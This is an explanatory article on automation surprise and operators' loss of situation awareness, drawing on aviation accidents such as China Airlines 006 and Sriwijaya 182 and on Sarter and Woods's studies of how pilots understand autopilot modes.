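# Automation surprise in shared control and how operators lose track of systems that act silently

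## What are automation surprise and loss of situation awareness?

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something that the person responsible for it did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have used the term mostly for airline cockpits, but a car's cruise control can also illustrate it.

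Suppose a driver is towing a caravan up a long hill on a hot day, with the cruise control holding 90 km/h. The cruise control opens the throttle further to keep that speed, but the driver's foot is off the accelerator, so they don't feel this through the pedal. A slow leak has meanwhile left the engine short of coolant, and the temperature gauge is creeping up while the speedometer still reads 90. Then the engine's electronics cut its power to protect it from the heat. The cruise control commands full throttle, but the car slows anyway, with a lorry close behind. The driver presses the accelerator, but the car doesn't respond, and they don't know why.

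The driver is the operator, the person responsible for the outcome of a task that a machine partly carries out. On the hill, the cruise control performed silent compensation, meaning that it corrected for a disturbance without giving the operator any sign that something needed correcting. It could compensate only up to the limit of its control authority, which here was a fully open throttle.

### What counts as a surprise

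Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, use the term "automation surprise" for situations in which the autoflight system catches the crew off guard by acting or failing to act. The surprise starts with a mismatch between what the crew believes the automation is doing, or is about to do, and what is actually the case. This mismatch can go unnoticed for some time. Drawing on their studies of airline pilots, Woods and Sarter report that crews seldom discover it from their displays and instead notice when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left to recover.

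Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model (the working idea of how the machine behaves) has gaps, and feedback about the machine's present and future behaviour is weak. Cruise control on a hill meets all three conditions. It opens the throttle by itself, few drivers have considered what happens once the throttle is fully open, and most dashboards do not show how far open it is.

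Automation can surprise people even when it is working correctly, although they often take the surprise for a fault. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe's *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* lists undetected sensor failures among the causes, but it also describes pilots surprised by autoflight systems that were working correctly. The same can happen with adaptive cruise control, which slows a car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. If a driver follows a lorry down a slow exit lane and the lorry turns off, the car accelerates towards the bend, as designed, because the road in front is now clear. A driver who knows that the cruise control is broken, by contrast, expects nothing from it and is not surprised.

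A mode error is a separate concept. A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to the same input or situation, and an operator makes a mode error by acting as though the system were in one mode when it is in another. For example, a driver might take a foot off the pedal believing that adaptive mode is on, when the car is in plain cruise mode and will hold its speed regardless of traffic. If the driver notices the wrong icon in time, the mode error causes no surprise. A surprise can also happen without a mode error, as it did on the hill, where nobody pressed a wrong button. Woods and Sarter treat mode errors as one of several possible triggers of surprise, along with mode changes that the system makes without the operator asking for them. In practice, the terms are used more loosely. Mauro and colleagues point out that "mode confusion" and "automation surprise" have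 both been used as names for the same class of problem.

Startle is a bodily reaction. Carter's slides for pilots, *Surprise & Startle*, quote the US Federal Aviation Administration's description of it as "an uncontrollable, automatic reflex" to a sudden and intense event. A bursting tyre will startle a driver. A needle that slips from 90 to 75 over ten seconds may surprise the driver without startling them. The FAA's description also requires the event to violate the pilot's expectations, which blurs the distinction between startle and surprise a little. Surprises in a cockpit can also come from sources other than automation. *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, names air traffic control, the state of the aircraft and the other crew members as triggers.

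### Situation awareness

Before the car slowed, the driver lacked situation awareness, which is perceiving what matters in the current situation, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley, an engineer whose account has become the standard, treats these as three levels, each of which depends on the one below.

At level 1, perception, the driver would notice that the temperature needle has moved, the engine sounds strained and the road is still climbing. At level 2, comprehension, the driver would conclude from these signs that the engine is working harder and harder to hold a steady speed and can't shed its heat. At level 3, projection, the driver would foresee a loss of power within the next few minutes and start looking for somewhere to pull over.

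A person can fail at any of these points, and the failures need different fixes. A brighter gauge helps a driver who never looked at it, but it does much less for one who saw the needle, blamed the hot weather and drove on.

Loss of awareness also differs from automation surprise in that it is a lasting condition, while a surprise is an event. The driver may have lost track of the engine fifteen minutes before anything happened. If the hill had been shorter, the car would have reached the top and cooled down, and the driver would never have learned how close the trouble was.

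### Out of the loop, and complacency

The loop in "out of the loop" is the control loop of engineering, in which a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it, senses the result and acts again. A driver with a foot on the accelerator is part of such a loop for speed, and cruise control takes the driver's place in it. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, trace the phrase to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. They show that some later writers on driving call drivers out of the loop as soon as they give up physical control, while others reserve the phrase for drivers who have stopped monitoring the system and the traffic. Merat and colleagues consider both physical control and monitoring, and add a middle position, "on the loop", for a driver who has given up physical control but is still monitoring.

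Surprise is a question of whether the operator could cope. Operators are out of the loop when they no longer follow the system closely enough to detect a problem and take over well, whether or not they are still using the controls. They can also be out of one loop and still in another. Merat and colleagues describe driving as a set of nested loops. The innermost is steering and speed control, which runs from moment to moment. Next come manoeuvres such as lane changes, which take seconds to minutes, and then navigation, which takes minutes to hours. Cruise control takes over only the speed part of the innermost loop. The driver on the hill was still steering, may have been watching the road carefully, and was out of the loop only with respect to the engine.

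Complacency is one explanation of how operators lose situation awareness. It means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so calling an operator complacent requires a standard for how often to check, such as how often a driver should look at a needle that has not moved in five years. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey assumed that such a standard exists, according to *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), which presents their account alongside a rival one. On their account, operators come to trust the system too much, shift their attention away from it, and lose awareness of what it is doing. This tendency grows stronger the longer nothing contradicts their trust.

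The rival account, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, focuses on how people make sense of what they see. Operators fit new observations into their current understanding of the situation, and they are surprised when something doesn't fit. The driver hears the engine labouring and attributes it to the hill, which is a reasonable explanation until the car slows down. On this account, the mistake comes more from not knowing how the automation behaves in these circumstances than from trusting it too much. A driver missing the gauge is consistent with both accounts, but they have different practical implications. According to *Models of Automation Surprise*, the complacency account supports making people more resistant to overtrust, while the sense-making account supports giving them practice with ambiguous and conflicting information.

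### Shared, traded and supervisory control

How easily operators lose track of a system also depends on how they divide the work with it. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) lists many overlapping names for this division, and *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) found little agreement even on what shared control is. Three terms are enough for most purposes.

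In shared control, human and machine act on the same task at the same time. A lane-keeping system that nudges the steering wheel while the driver is holding it is an example. Something has to combine the two inputs, and the simplest rule is a weighted sum:

u = (1 − α) · u_human + α · u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the vehicle, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the machine's input against the operator's. This weight is a second sense of the machine's "control authority". If α is 0.3 and the driver steers 10 degrees to the left while the machine would go straight, the car receives a command of 7 degrees to the left. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) calls the explicit combination of two inputs direct blending. In indirect blending, the command is the solution to an optimisation problem. One such scheme changes the human's command only if it would lead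 to an inevitable collision.

In traded control, the human and the machine take turns, with only one in charge at any moment. For example, a driver stops beside a parking space and presses a button, the car parks itself, and the driver takes over again. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* classifies this as shared control, calling it a form of switching in which the robot carries out a sub-task for a while. When discussing awareness, however, it is useful to distinguish taking turns from acting at the same time, because taking turns requires the operator to be ready for a handover. When both act at once, there is no handover, but the operator has to work out how much of the result the machine caused.

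Under supervisory control, the machine acts while the human sets goals, monitors and intervenes. *C3A* (2017), which is about an intelligent wheelchair, notes that this may be necessary when the robot is far away or when one person looks after many robots. For example, a warehouse worker might assign destinations to thirty carrier robots and step in when one gets stuck. One device can fall under more than one category of control. With cruise control, the driver and the machine trade control of the accelerator, and the driver supervises the speed while the machine has control.

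Shared autonomy is a form of shared control in which a robot infers the user's goal and helps to reach it. For example, when someone uses a joystick to move a robot arm towards a table with a cup and a plate on it, the robot estimates that the cup is the target and bends the arm's path towards it. *Independence in the Home* (2023), about a household robot for a person with quadriplegia, describes the typical method as inferring the user's intention from their input and then blending in assistance. The operator must then also keep track of the robot's current guess, which can be wrong.

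### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that automation can leave its operators worse prepared in *Ironies of Automation*, which deals mainly with process plants and includes some examples from the flight deck. She describes two ironies in designers' attempts to remove human operators they consider unreliable. First, designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of operating problems. Second, designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including dealing with emergencies, to which nobody may have given much thought.

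Handling an emergency depends partly on manual skill. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. The judgement of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so years of watching an automatic controller can leave an expert performing like a beginner. After taking over, such an operator will have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over when something is wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than average.

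Knowledge also fades without use. People remember best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also lose what she called working storage, a running picture of the process made up of predictions and decisions instead of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and she noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. This part of her argument fits the driver on the hill, who still knows how to use an accelerator but doesn't know what the engine has been doing for the last ten minutes.

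Bainbridge thought it close to impossible for a person to monitor an automatic system effectively. She cited vigilance research indicating that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because it was installed to decide faster than a person and take more into account. They can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Automatic control can even hide a failure by correcting for its effects until it is too late, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The psychologist Donald Norman later identified poor feedback,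 rather than automation itself, as the central problem.

She supported automation for failures that develop within seconds, holding that only a reliable automatic response can handle them and that nobody should build the plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Where there is more time, she suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover those faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to the whole discipline of human factors, which tends to treat human variability as a liability although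 few of its standard remedies would work without it.

Bainbridge did not quantify how much skill or knowledge operators lose. She argued from scattered studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and her case is strongest as an account of what could go wrong and why. Her final irony is that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training, because operators who rarely have to step in do not get the practice that daily alarms would give them.

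## How does a machine that quietly corrects a problem hide it from the operator?

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure. This happens because operators mostly watch an outcome, such as speed or heading, which shows only the part of a problem that the machine has not corrected. As long as the machine can compensate, the outcome stays close to its target, however large the problem has become.

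### The arithmetic of silent compensation

Take a boat with two engines and an autopilot that holds a heading by turning the rudder. The right-hand engine is slowly losing power, so the boat tends to swing to the right, and the autopilot applies left rudder to keep it straight. Call the disturbance d(t), measured as the angle of rudder that would cancel it at time t. If the autopilot can turn the rudder no further than u_max, its correction is

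u(t) = min(d(t), u_max)

and the part that shows up on the compass is the remainder, d(t) − u(t). Suppose that the disturbance starts at zero and grows by 0.5 degrees a minute, and that the limit is 10 degrees.

| Minute | Disturbance d | Correction u | Remainder d − u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

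For 20 minutes, the autopilot's corrections keep the compass reading just as it would with two healthy engines. Then the autopilot can correct no further and the boat starts to swing, which looks to the person at the helm like the beginning of the trouble.

The size of the swing is also misleading. At minute 22 the disturbance is 11 degrees, but only 1 degree is uncorrected. If the helmsman switches the autopilot off to steer by hand and the rudder returns to the centre, the uncorrected part immediately jumps from 1 degree to 11.

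An alert could monitor the correction instead of the heading. Set at 30% of the limit, it would sound when the rudder reached 3 degrees, at minute 6, and leave 14 minutes before the limit. For a steadily growing disturbance the warning time is

(1 − f) · u_max / g

where f is the fraction of the limit at which the alert sounds and g is the rate of growth. If the engine lost power ten times as fast, the same alert would leave 84 seconds. Bainbridge had proposed something similar in general terms: automatic systems should also monitor for unusual movement in the variables.

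Real systems are more complicated than this model. Most controllers respond to an error, so a little of the disturbance usually shows as a slight lean or drift. A sudden disturbance larger than the limit shows at once. The limit can also shrink, because the drag of a turned rudder helps to slow the boat, and a rudder has less effect at lower speeds. A wave may require 3 degrees of rudder for a few seconds, so an alert set that low would sound needlessly unless it ignored brief corrections. Finally, the model shows the operator only the heading, but many boats also have a rudder indicator on the dashboard.

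### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet. It had been in the air for nearly ten hours and was about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder and the crew's statements.

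Shortly after 10:10 Pacific time, turbulence increased the aircraft's speed, and the autothrottle reduced thrust on all four engines. About a minute later it advanced the throttles again. Three engines responded, but the outer engine on the right wing did not, and it flamed out at about 10:12:42. When an aircraft has more thrust on the left than on the right, its nose swings right and its right wing drops.

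Pilots counter this mainly with the rudder, the surface on the tail fin that swings the nose. This autopilot could not use the rudder and controlled the aircraft sideways only with the ailerons, hinged surfaces on the trailing edges of the wings, and the spoilers, panels on top of the wings. Both roll the aircraft, so the autopilot could hold the right wing up but could not directly cancel the swing of the nose. As its correction grew, it turned the pilots' control wheel further to the left. It could turn the wheel at most 22.9 degrees, less than half the wheel's range, since the recorder later showed deflections of more than 55 degrees in each direction.

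| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left, then back to centre | 64° right |

Until the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft behaved much like the boat in its first 20 minutes. The wings stayed within a few degrees of level. The heading drifted by about 4 degrees over nearly three minutes, a change the NTSB considered almost imperceptible.

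The captain was watching the falling airspeed. At about 10:14:30 he took the autopilot out of altitude hold and used a small wheel on its control panel to lower the nose. The speed kept dropping, so at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster by hand. He had not applied any rudder. Within three or four seconds the control wheel returned to the centre, ending the left roll command that the autopilot had been holding. The disconnection removed the last opposition to an upset that was already under way, with the aircraft banked at 64 degrees.

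The jump was sharper in a 1992 accident near Guilin, China, described by FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet. One thrust lever failed to move with the other, and the autopilot used the ailerons to keep the wings level despite the uneven thrust. When it reached the limit of aileron travel, the aircraft began to roll slowly. An input on the control column then cut off the autopilot's correction, and the aircraft began to roll fast.

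Flight 006 went into cloud. The horizon lines on the attitude indicators, the instruments that show bank and pitch, swung to the vertical, and both pilots thought the instruments had failed. The NTSB found no evidence that they had, and concluded that the pilots had become disoriented. The aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, rolled through a full circle, and at one point was pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down. It came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, where the captain could see the real horizon, and he levelled off at about 9,500 feet. Forces of up to five times gravity had torn large pieces from the horizontal tail. Two people were seriously injured, and the crew landed safely at San Francisco.

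### What the autopilot hid

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with an in-flight malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments properly, which led him to lose control. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot after the loss of thrust as a contributing factor. It also considered fatigue, because it was past two in the morning in Taipei, but found that the evidence did not support it as an explanation for his performance.

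The NTSB's analysis added that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The engine failure itself remained visible to the crew. The flight engineer saw on his gauges that the fourth engine had not picked up, tried its throttle by hand and told the captain when he judged that it had flamed out. The captain ordered a restart, although the aircraft was well above the 30,000-foot ceiling for one. Another engine warning would therefore have given the crew no new information. They lacked a sense of how much of the autopilot's control authority the dead engine was using.

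An alert set at 30% of the autopilot's 22.9-degree limit would have triggered with the wheel at just under 7 degrees. The wheel had settled at about 7 degrees by 10:12:30, 73 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 2 minutes 20 seconds before the captain disconnected it. We can't know whether a crew busy with an engine would have acted on the alert. The margin was also much shorter than the early figures suggested, because the flameout then moved the wheel from 7 degrees to 20 in about half a minute.

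The autopilot's correction, which the captain hadn't noticed, was also contributing to the loss of airspeed he was focused on fixing. An aircraft that counters uneven thrust with roll instead of rudder flies slightly sideways, which adds drag and slows it down. At lower speed, the same aileron movement produces less force, so the autopilot has to move the ailerons further.

The procedure in his training manual for an engine failure on autopilot was to add thrust and trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and only then to disconnect the autopilot. In effect, this used the angle of the wheel to gauge how much more rudder was needed. The autopilot could not move the rudder, but the NTSB noted that the rudder trim had enough range to balance a failed outer engine.

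Masking explains only part of the accident. From 10:13:58 the right bank was visible on the attitude indicator, directly beside the airspeed indicator that the captain was watching, but he missed it for about 50 seconds. By then the autopilot was no longer fully correcting the problem, and the failure was one of attention, which the NTSB emphasized in its probable cause. Several minutes of level wings may have made the attitude indicator seem safe to ignore, but the flight recorder data can't show whether they did. The outcome wasn't inevitable either, since the same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the previous four days, and both times the crew descended, restarted it and carried on.

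Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for a Royal Society meeting that was published in 1990, tells the same story in four sentences. An outer engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates until it reaches its limit, and the crew, with too little time to find the cause, goes into a vertical dive of 31,500 feet. Norman describes the mechanism correctly, but he says the crew was unaware of the developing problem, when they had known about the engine for at least a minute before the autopilot reached its limit. He also leaves out the disconnection. The NTSB disagreed with him about the time available, holding that the crew had more than enough to react properly, counting from the loss of thrust. The two accounts differ partly because they count from different moments. A crew that notices nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit has little time to respond, even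 if the fault began three minutes earlier.

### The fuel leak and the talkative first officer

A second case in Norman's paper ended better. It comes from a February 1987 report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary accounts from the people involved. Shortly after a three-engined aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer, who looked after its systems, told the captain that he was feeding all three engines from tank 2 but the fuel level in tank 3 was dropping.

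The captain sent the second officer into the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right and told the first officer, who was flying, to take the autopilot off and check. With it off, the aircraft tended to roll. The second officer came back and reported that fuel was streaming from the wing. By this point the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly holding it level.

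Disconnecting the autopilot worked here as a test. It removed the correction and exposed the whole disturbance, which was small enough for a pilot to handle, and the pilots were expecting something. On flight 006, the captain disconnected the autopilot when it was already at its limit, while trying to fix something else.

Norman then proposes two thought experiments, in which a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both arrangements are automatic, since someone or something else is flying. But as the engine weakened or the fuel drained, the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more" and wonder aloud why.

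That remark gives the size and trend of the correction, which the heading and the level wings conceal, without diagnosing the cause. The second officer's comment about the fuel gauge worked in much the same way. He didn't know what the reading meant, but his comment got the captain looking around the cockpit.

Norman thought autopilots gave no such hints because the automation doesn't need them. A designer whose task is to keep the wings level has finished when they stay level, and telling the crew looks like an extra. He thought it would be easy to write a program that watched for growing wheel deflection, but hard to write one that could also report slightly different anomalies in other systems without interrupting the crew too often. He concluded that the automation of his day had an intermediate level of intelligence, enough to take over the work but not enough to handle every abnormality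 or keep people informed. He thought that either less intelligence or more would be an improvement.

### Is missing feedback the real problem?

The title of Norman's paper puts "problem" in quotation marks because he thought critics were wrong to blame automation itself. He argued that the trouble came from a lack of continual feedback and interaction.

As an example of the same trouble without automation, he cites a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts on the approach, and the captain answered none of them. The first officer did not find this strange, because the captain seldom answered. The captain was also the president of the airline and had recently hired him. In fact the captain was incapacitated, and may have been dead. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly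 incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise what was wrong and correct it.

These cases show that a silent person can be as hard to read as a silent autopilot. They also weaken the thought experiment, which depends on a first officer who speaks up and a captain who listens. Norman was planning a formal experiment on the comparison, but in the paper he bases the comparison on how he expects a good crew to behave.

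A more serious difficulty, as Norman himself points out, is that the feedback was there. In both the engine and fuel cases, the autopilot turned the control wheel in plain view of the pilots. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. Norman and his colleagues decided afterwards that the wheel's position was not a very noticeable clue.

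The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2024) describes a similar recent incident in Australia, in which one pilot mistakenly held the rudder trim control fully to the left while waiting for the cabin door to open. The autopilot countered the growing yaw with more and more right aileron, and the control wheel turned to match. Both pilots scanned the flight instruments during this time, and one noticed the start of a slight left turn on the navigation display. Neither identified anything abnormal, even though the turned control wheel was a short distance in front of them.

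In these cases the cockpit did contain some sign of the correction, so "lack of feedback" is true only in the sense that no one noticed it. The term could then apply to every accident of this kind, since any signal that a crew overlooks counts as inadequate feedback after the fact. The claim needs a standard set in advance, such as how quickly a typical crew notices a given cue while busy with something else. The simulator re-enactment was a step in that direction, though with only one crew.

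The NTSB argued that if the captain had disconnected the autopilot when the engine first failed to respond, he would have had to make the corrections himself and would probably have been more alert to the growing imbalance. A pilot holding the wheel can feel its angle and the effort needed to hold it there without looking. On flight 006 the captain's hands were off the wheel, so he had to look at it to know its angle, and it was outside his regular scan of the instruments.

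Manual control gives operators feedback about a correction as they make it, and automation removes that feedback unless a designer replaces it. This is a problem for the view that automation is not to blame. Norman's argument holds up better as advice about what to repair than as an account of the cause. The NTSB's point concerned the few minutes after something had gone wrong, and it doesn't follow that pilots should fly by hand for ten hours.

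Operators also seem more likely to notice a correction when they already suspect a problem. In another ATSB investigation, the crew had received messages about abnormalities in the right engine hours before landing, and during the descent they saw that it was slow to respond. When the thrust became badly uneven, the captain noticed the autopilot's rudder input shortly before the engine-failure message appeared. This is a single case with a different autopilot, but the captain had reason to look for a correction, as did the captain in the fuel-leak report.

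### Monitoring the correction automatically

Engineers have since built versions of the program that Norman thought would be easy to write. *UPRT comments on Sriwijaya 182*, a set of slides from the US regulator, the FAA, describes one on modern Boeing 737s. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, disengages if thrust differs significantly between the engines and the control wheel is turned beyond a set tolerance to correct for it.

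Such a monitor can fail if its inputs are wrong. On 9 January 2021, an older 737 belonging to Sriwijaya Air crashed into the sea after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. Its right thrust lever had failed to move back when the autothrottle called for less power. The autothrottle compensated by moving the left lever back further, which met the target for total power but made the imbalance worse. The aircraft had a monitor that used the position of the spoilers to detect uneven thrust and disengage the autothrottle. FlightGlobal reports that investigators believe an erroneous spoiler signal kept the monitor from working as intended. TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) counts 65 reports of trouble with the autothrottle in the maintenance logs since 2013, so pilots already had little reason to trust it.

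Norman would have had another objection to a single trigger. He blamed much of the trouble with cockpit alarms on instruments that each sounded a buzzer at one fixed threshold, and he wanted continual, unobtrusive information instead. In a later talk on cars, *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), he said the most critical thing for the machine to report is how close the limit is, because a driver may have only a second or two to react. One of his examples was the parking sensor, which beeps faster as the car approaches an obstacle. He also warned that too many signals are worse than too few, a trade-off that later experiments have tried to measure.

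A correction can mislead even an operator who notices it. On the Sriwijaya flight, the control wheel was turned right for an intended right turn while uneven thrust rolled the aircraft left. The Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-524 (WL) PK-CLC, Saturday 9 January 2021* reproduces the investigators' list of contributing factors, which includes the possibility that the pilots took the wheel's position to mean that the aircraft was rolling too far right. A wheel turned right can mean that the aircraft is banking right, or that the autopilot is resisting something pulling it left. To tell which, the pilots needed to check the wheel against the attitude indicator, which the investigators found they had not monitored adequately.

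## Why are trained pilots surprised by automation that works as designed?

On flight 006, the autopilot was compensating for a failed engine, but automation can also surprise pilots when nothing has failed. One Boeing 737-300 crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They complied without changing the cruise altitude stored in the aircraft's computer. When the aircraft reached the point where the automatic descent was due to begin, it didn't descend, even though the right systems were switched on. The airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190 before the pilots worked out what was wrong. When they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The airspeed rose to the limit, and an alert went off at air traffic control.

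The computer was working as programmed, using an altitude the crew had left in it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report this incident and many others from pilots of the 737-300, an airliner whose "glass cockpit" has computer screens in place of many of the older dials.

Pilots give instructions to the flight management system in two places. They type a route with altitudes and speeds on a keyboard with a small screen, and the system follows it from point to point. For a quick change, they use the mode control panel, where they dial in a single heading, speed or altitude and press a button for the mode that will reach it. Abbreviations on the attitude indicator show which modes are active.

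### Modes that change by themselves

Mode awareness means knowing what the automation is doing in its present mode and what it will do next. With a simple device, knowing the current setting may be enough. Sarter and Woods argue that pilots in a glass cockpit also have to anticipate what the system will do, because its modes can change without anyone pressing a button.

Some mode changes happen when the aircraft reaches a target. For example, the system switches from a climb mode to an altitude-hold mode as the aircraft levels off, and the pilot must select a climb mode again before the next climb. Other mode changes protect the aircraft from an unsafe instruction. Suppose a pilot selects vertical speed mode and asks for a very steep climb. The mode holds the rate of climb, so if the engines cannot sustain it, the airspeed drops. Once the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the system switches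 to level change mode, which restores the airspeed by reducing the rate of climb. The aircraft suddenly climbs much less steeply, although the pilot has touched nothing since selecting the first mode.

The cockpit displays these changes. On many Boeing aircraft, a green box appears briefly around the name of the new mode, but the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research indicating that pilots miss 30–40% of the changes. That figure probably overstates the danger, since a pilot who expects the aircraft to level off loses little by missing the label that confirms it. Missing a change is harmful when the pilot also didn't expect it.

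Woods and Sarter distinguish available data from what they call observability, which depends on how much mental work it takes to interpret the data. A mode label is available to anyone who looks, but the pilot still has to remember what the mode does, find its targets on another display and work out what will happen when the aircraft reaches them. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". They concluded that designers who give machines more power and independence also need to make the machines' activity easier to observe. Otherwise, a powerful system can carry out a long sequence of actions before its operator sees anything wrong.

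### What pilots knew about their own automation

Sarter and Woods began by surveying 737-300 pilots at one airline. They asked for detailed descriptions of incidents and reused statements that the psychologist Earl Wiener had put to Boeing 757 pilots. Among Wiener's pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% said that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said that there were modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods sent their survey to 887 pilots, and 45% of the 135 who replied agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand.

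Only 15% responded, and people with a story to tell may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general. The descriptions are more useful. In 38 reports, pilots had trouble with how the system calculates and follows a vertical path, which they could not picture. Another 28 concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, most often from vertical speed to level change. In 54 reports, pilots had trouble entering data, largely because the airline used three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one aircraft could fail in another.

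The researchers then watched ten crews in 15 simulator sessions as they trained for the 737-300. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, but many pilots still had gaps in their understanding at the end. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff but be unable to work out what it would do if the crew abandoned the takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but fails to apply when it is needed.

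They designed an experiment to expose such gaps. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were about to finish their training. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions in quiet moments.

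| Task or question | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up an approach | Fewer than 6 had difficulty with any of them |
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode labels during takeoff | 5 named both |
| Give the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew it |
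| Name the three ways to leave approach mode after it has locked on to the landing signals | 3 named all three, and 7 knew none |

The abandoned takeoff was the most worrying result. Below 64 knots, this autothrottle drives the throttles towards takeoff power. If the pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots described pulling the throttles back, applying reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Of the four who did, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

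During the flight itself, eight of the 20 pilots selected approach mode without first dialling a lower altitude on the mode control panel, and were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend. The system was holding the altitude set on the panel. When the signal that guides the descent to the runway failed, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the relevant instrument. The only sign was that some markings had disappeared from the instrument.

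Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new values for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed substantially on only three other tasks. Several pilots had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that routine flying hides these gaps because pilots keep to a few familiar methods and rarely face situations that would expose what they don't know.

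The participants were a small group of volunteers, and much of the evidence comes from what they said they would do, so the study shows what pilots knew more convincingly than how they would have acted. Some might have held the throttles back if they had felt them moving under their hands, as a few argued in the debriefing. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who doesn't expect the throttles to advance has no reason to hold them.

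### A wrong model or missing information

Pilots predict what the automation will do by combining their mental model of how it works with information about its current state. The prediction can fail because the model is wrong, or because the information is wrong or missing. Mauro argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that these causes require different remedies.

The approach-mode surprise could arise either way. One pilot may not know that the aircraft will stay at the altitude on the panel. Showing that altitude in larger digits would not help, because the pilot would not see why it mattered. Another may know the rule but mistakenly believe that a colleague has already dialled in a lower altitude. More teaching about the rule would not help this pilot, who needs a display that makes the actual setting hard to miss.

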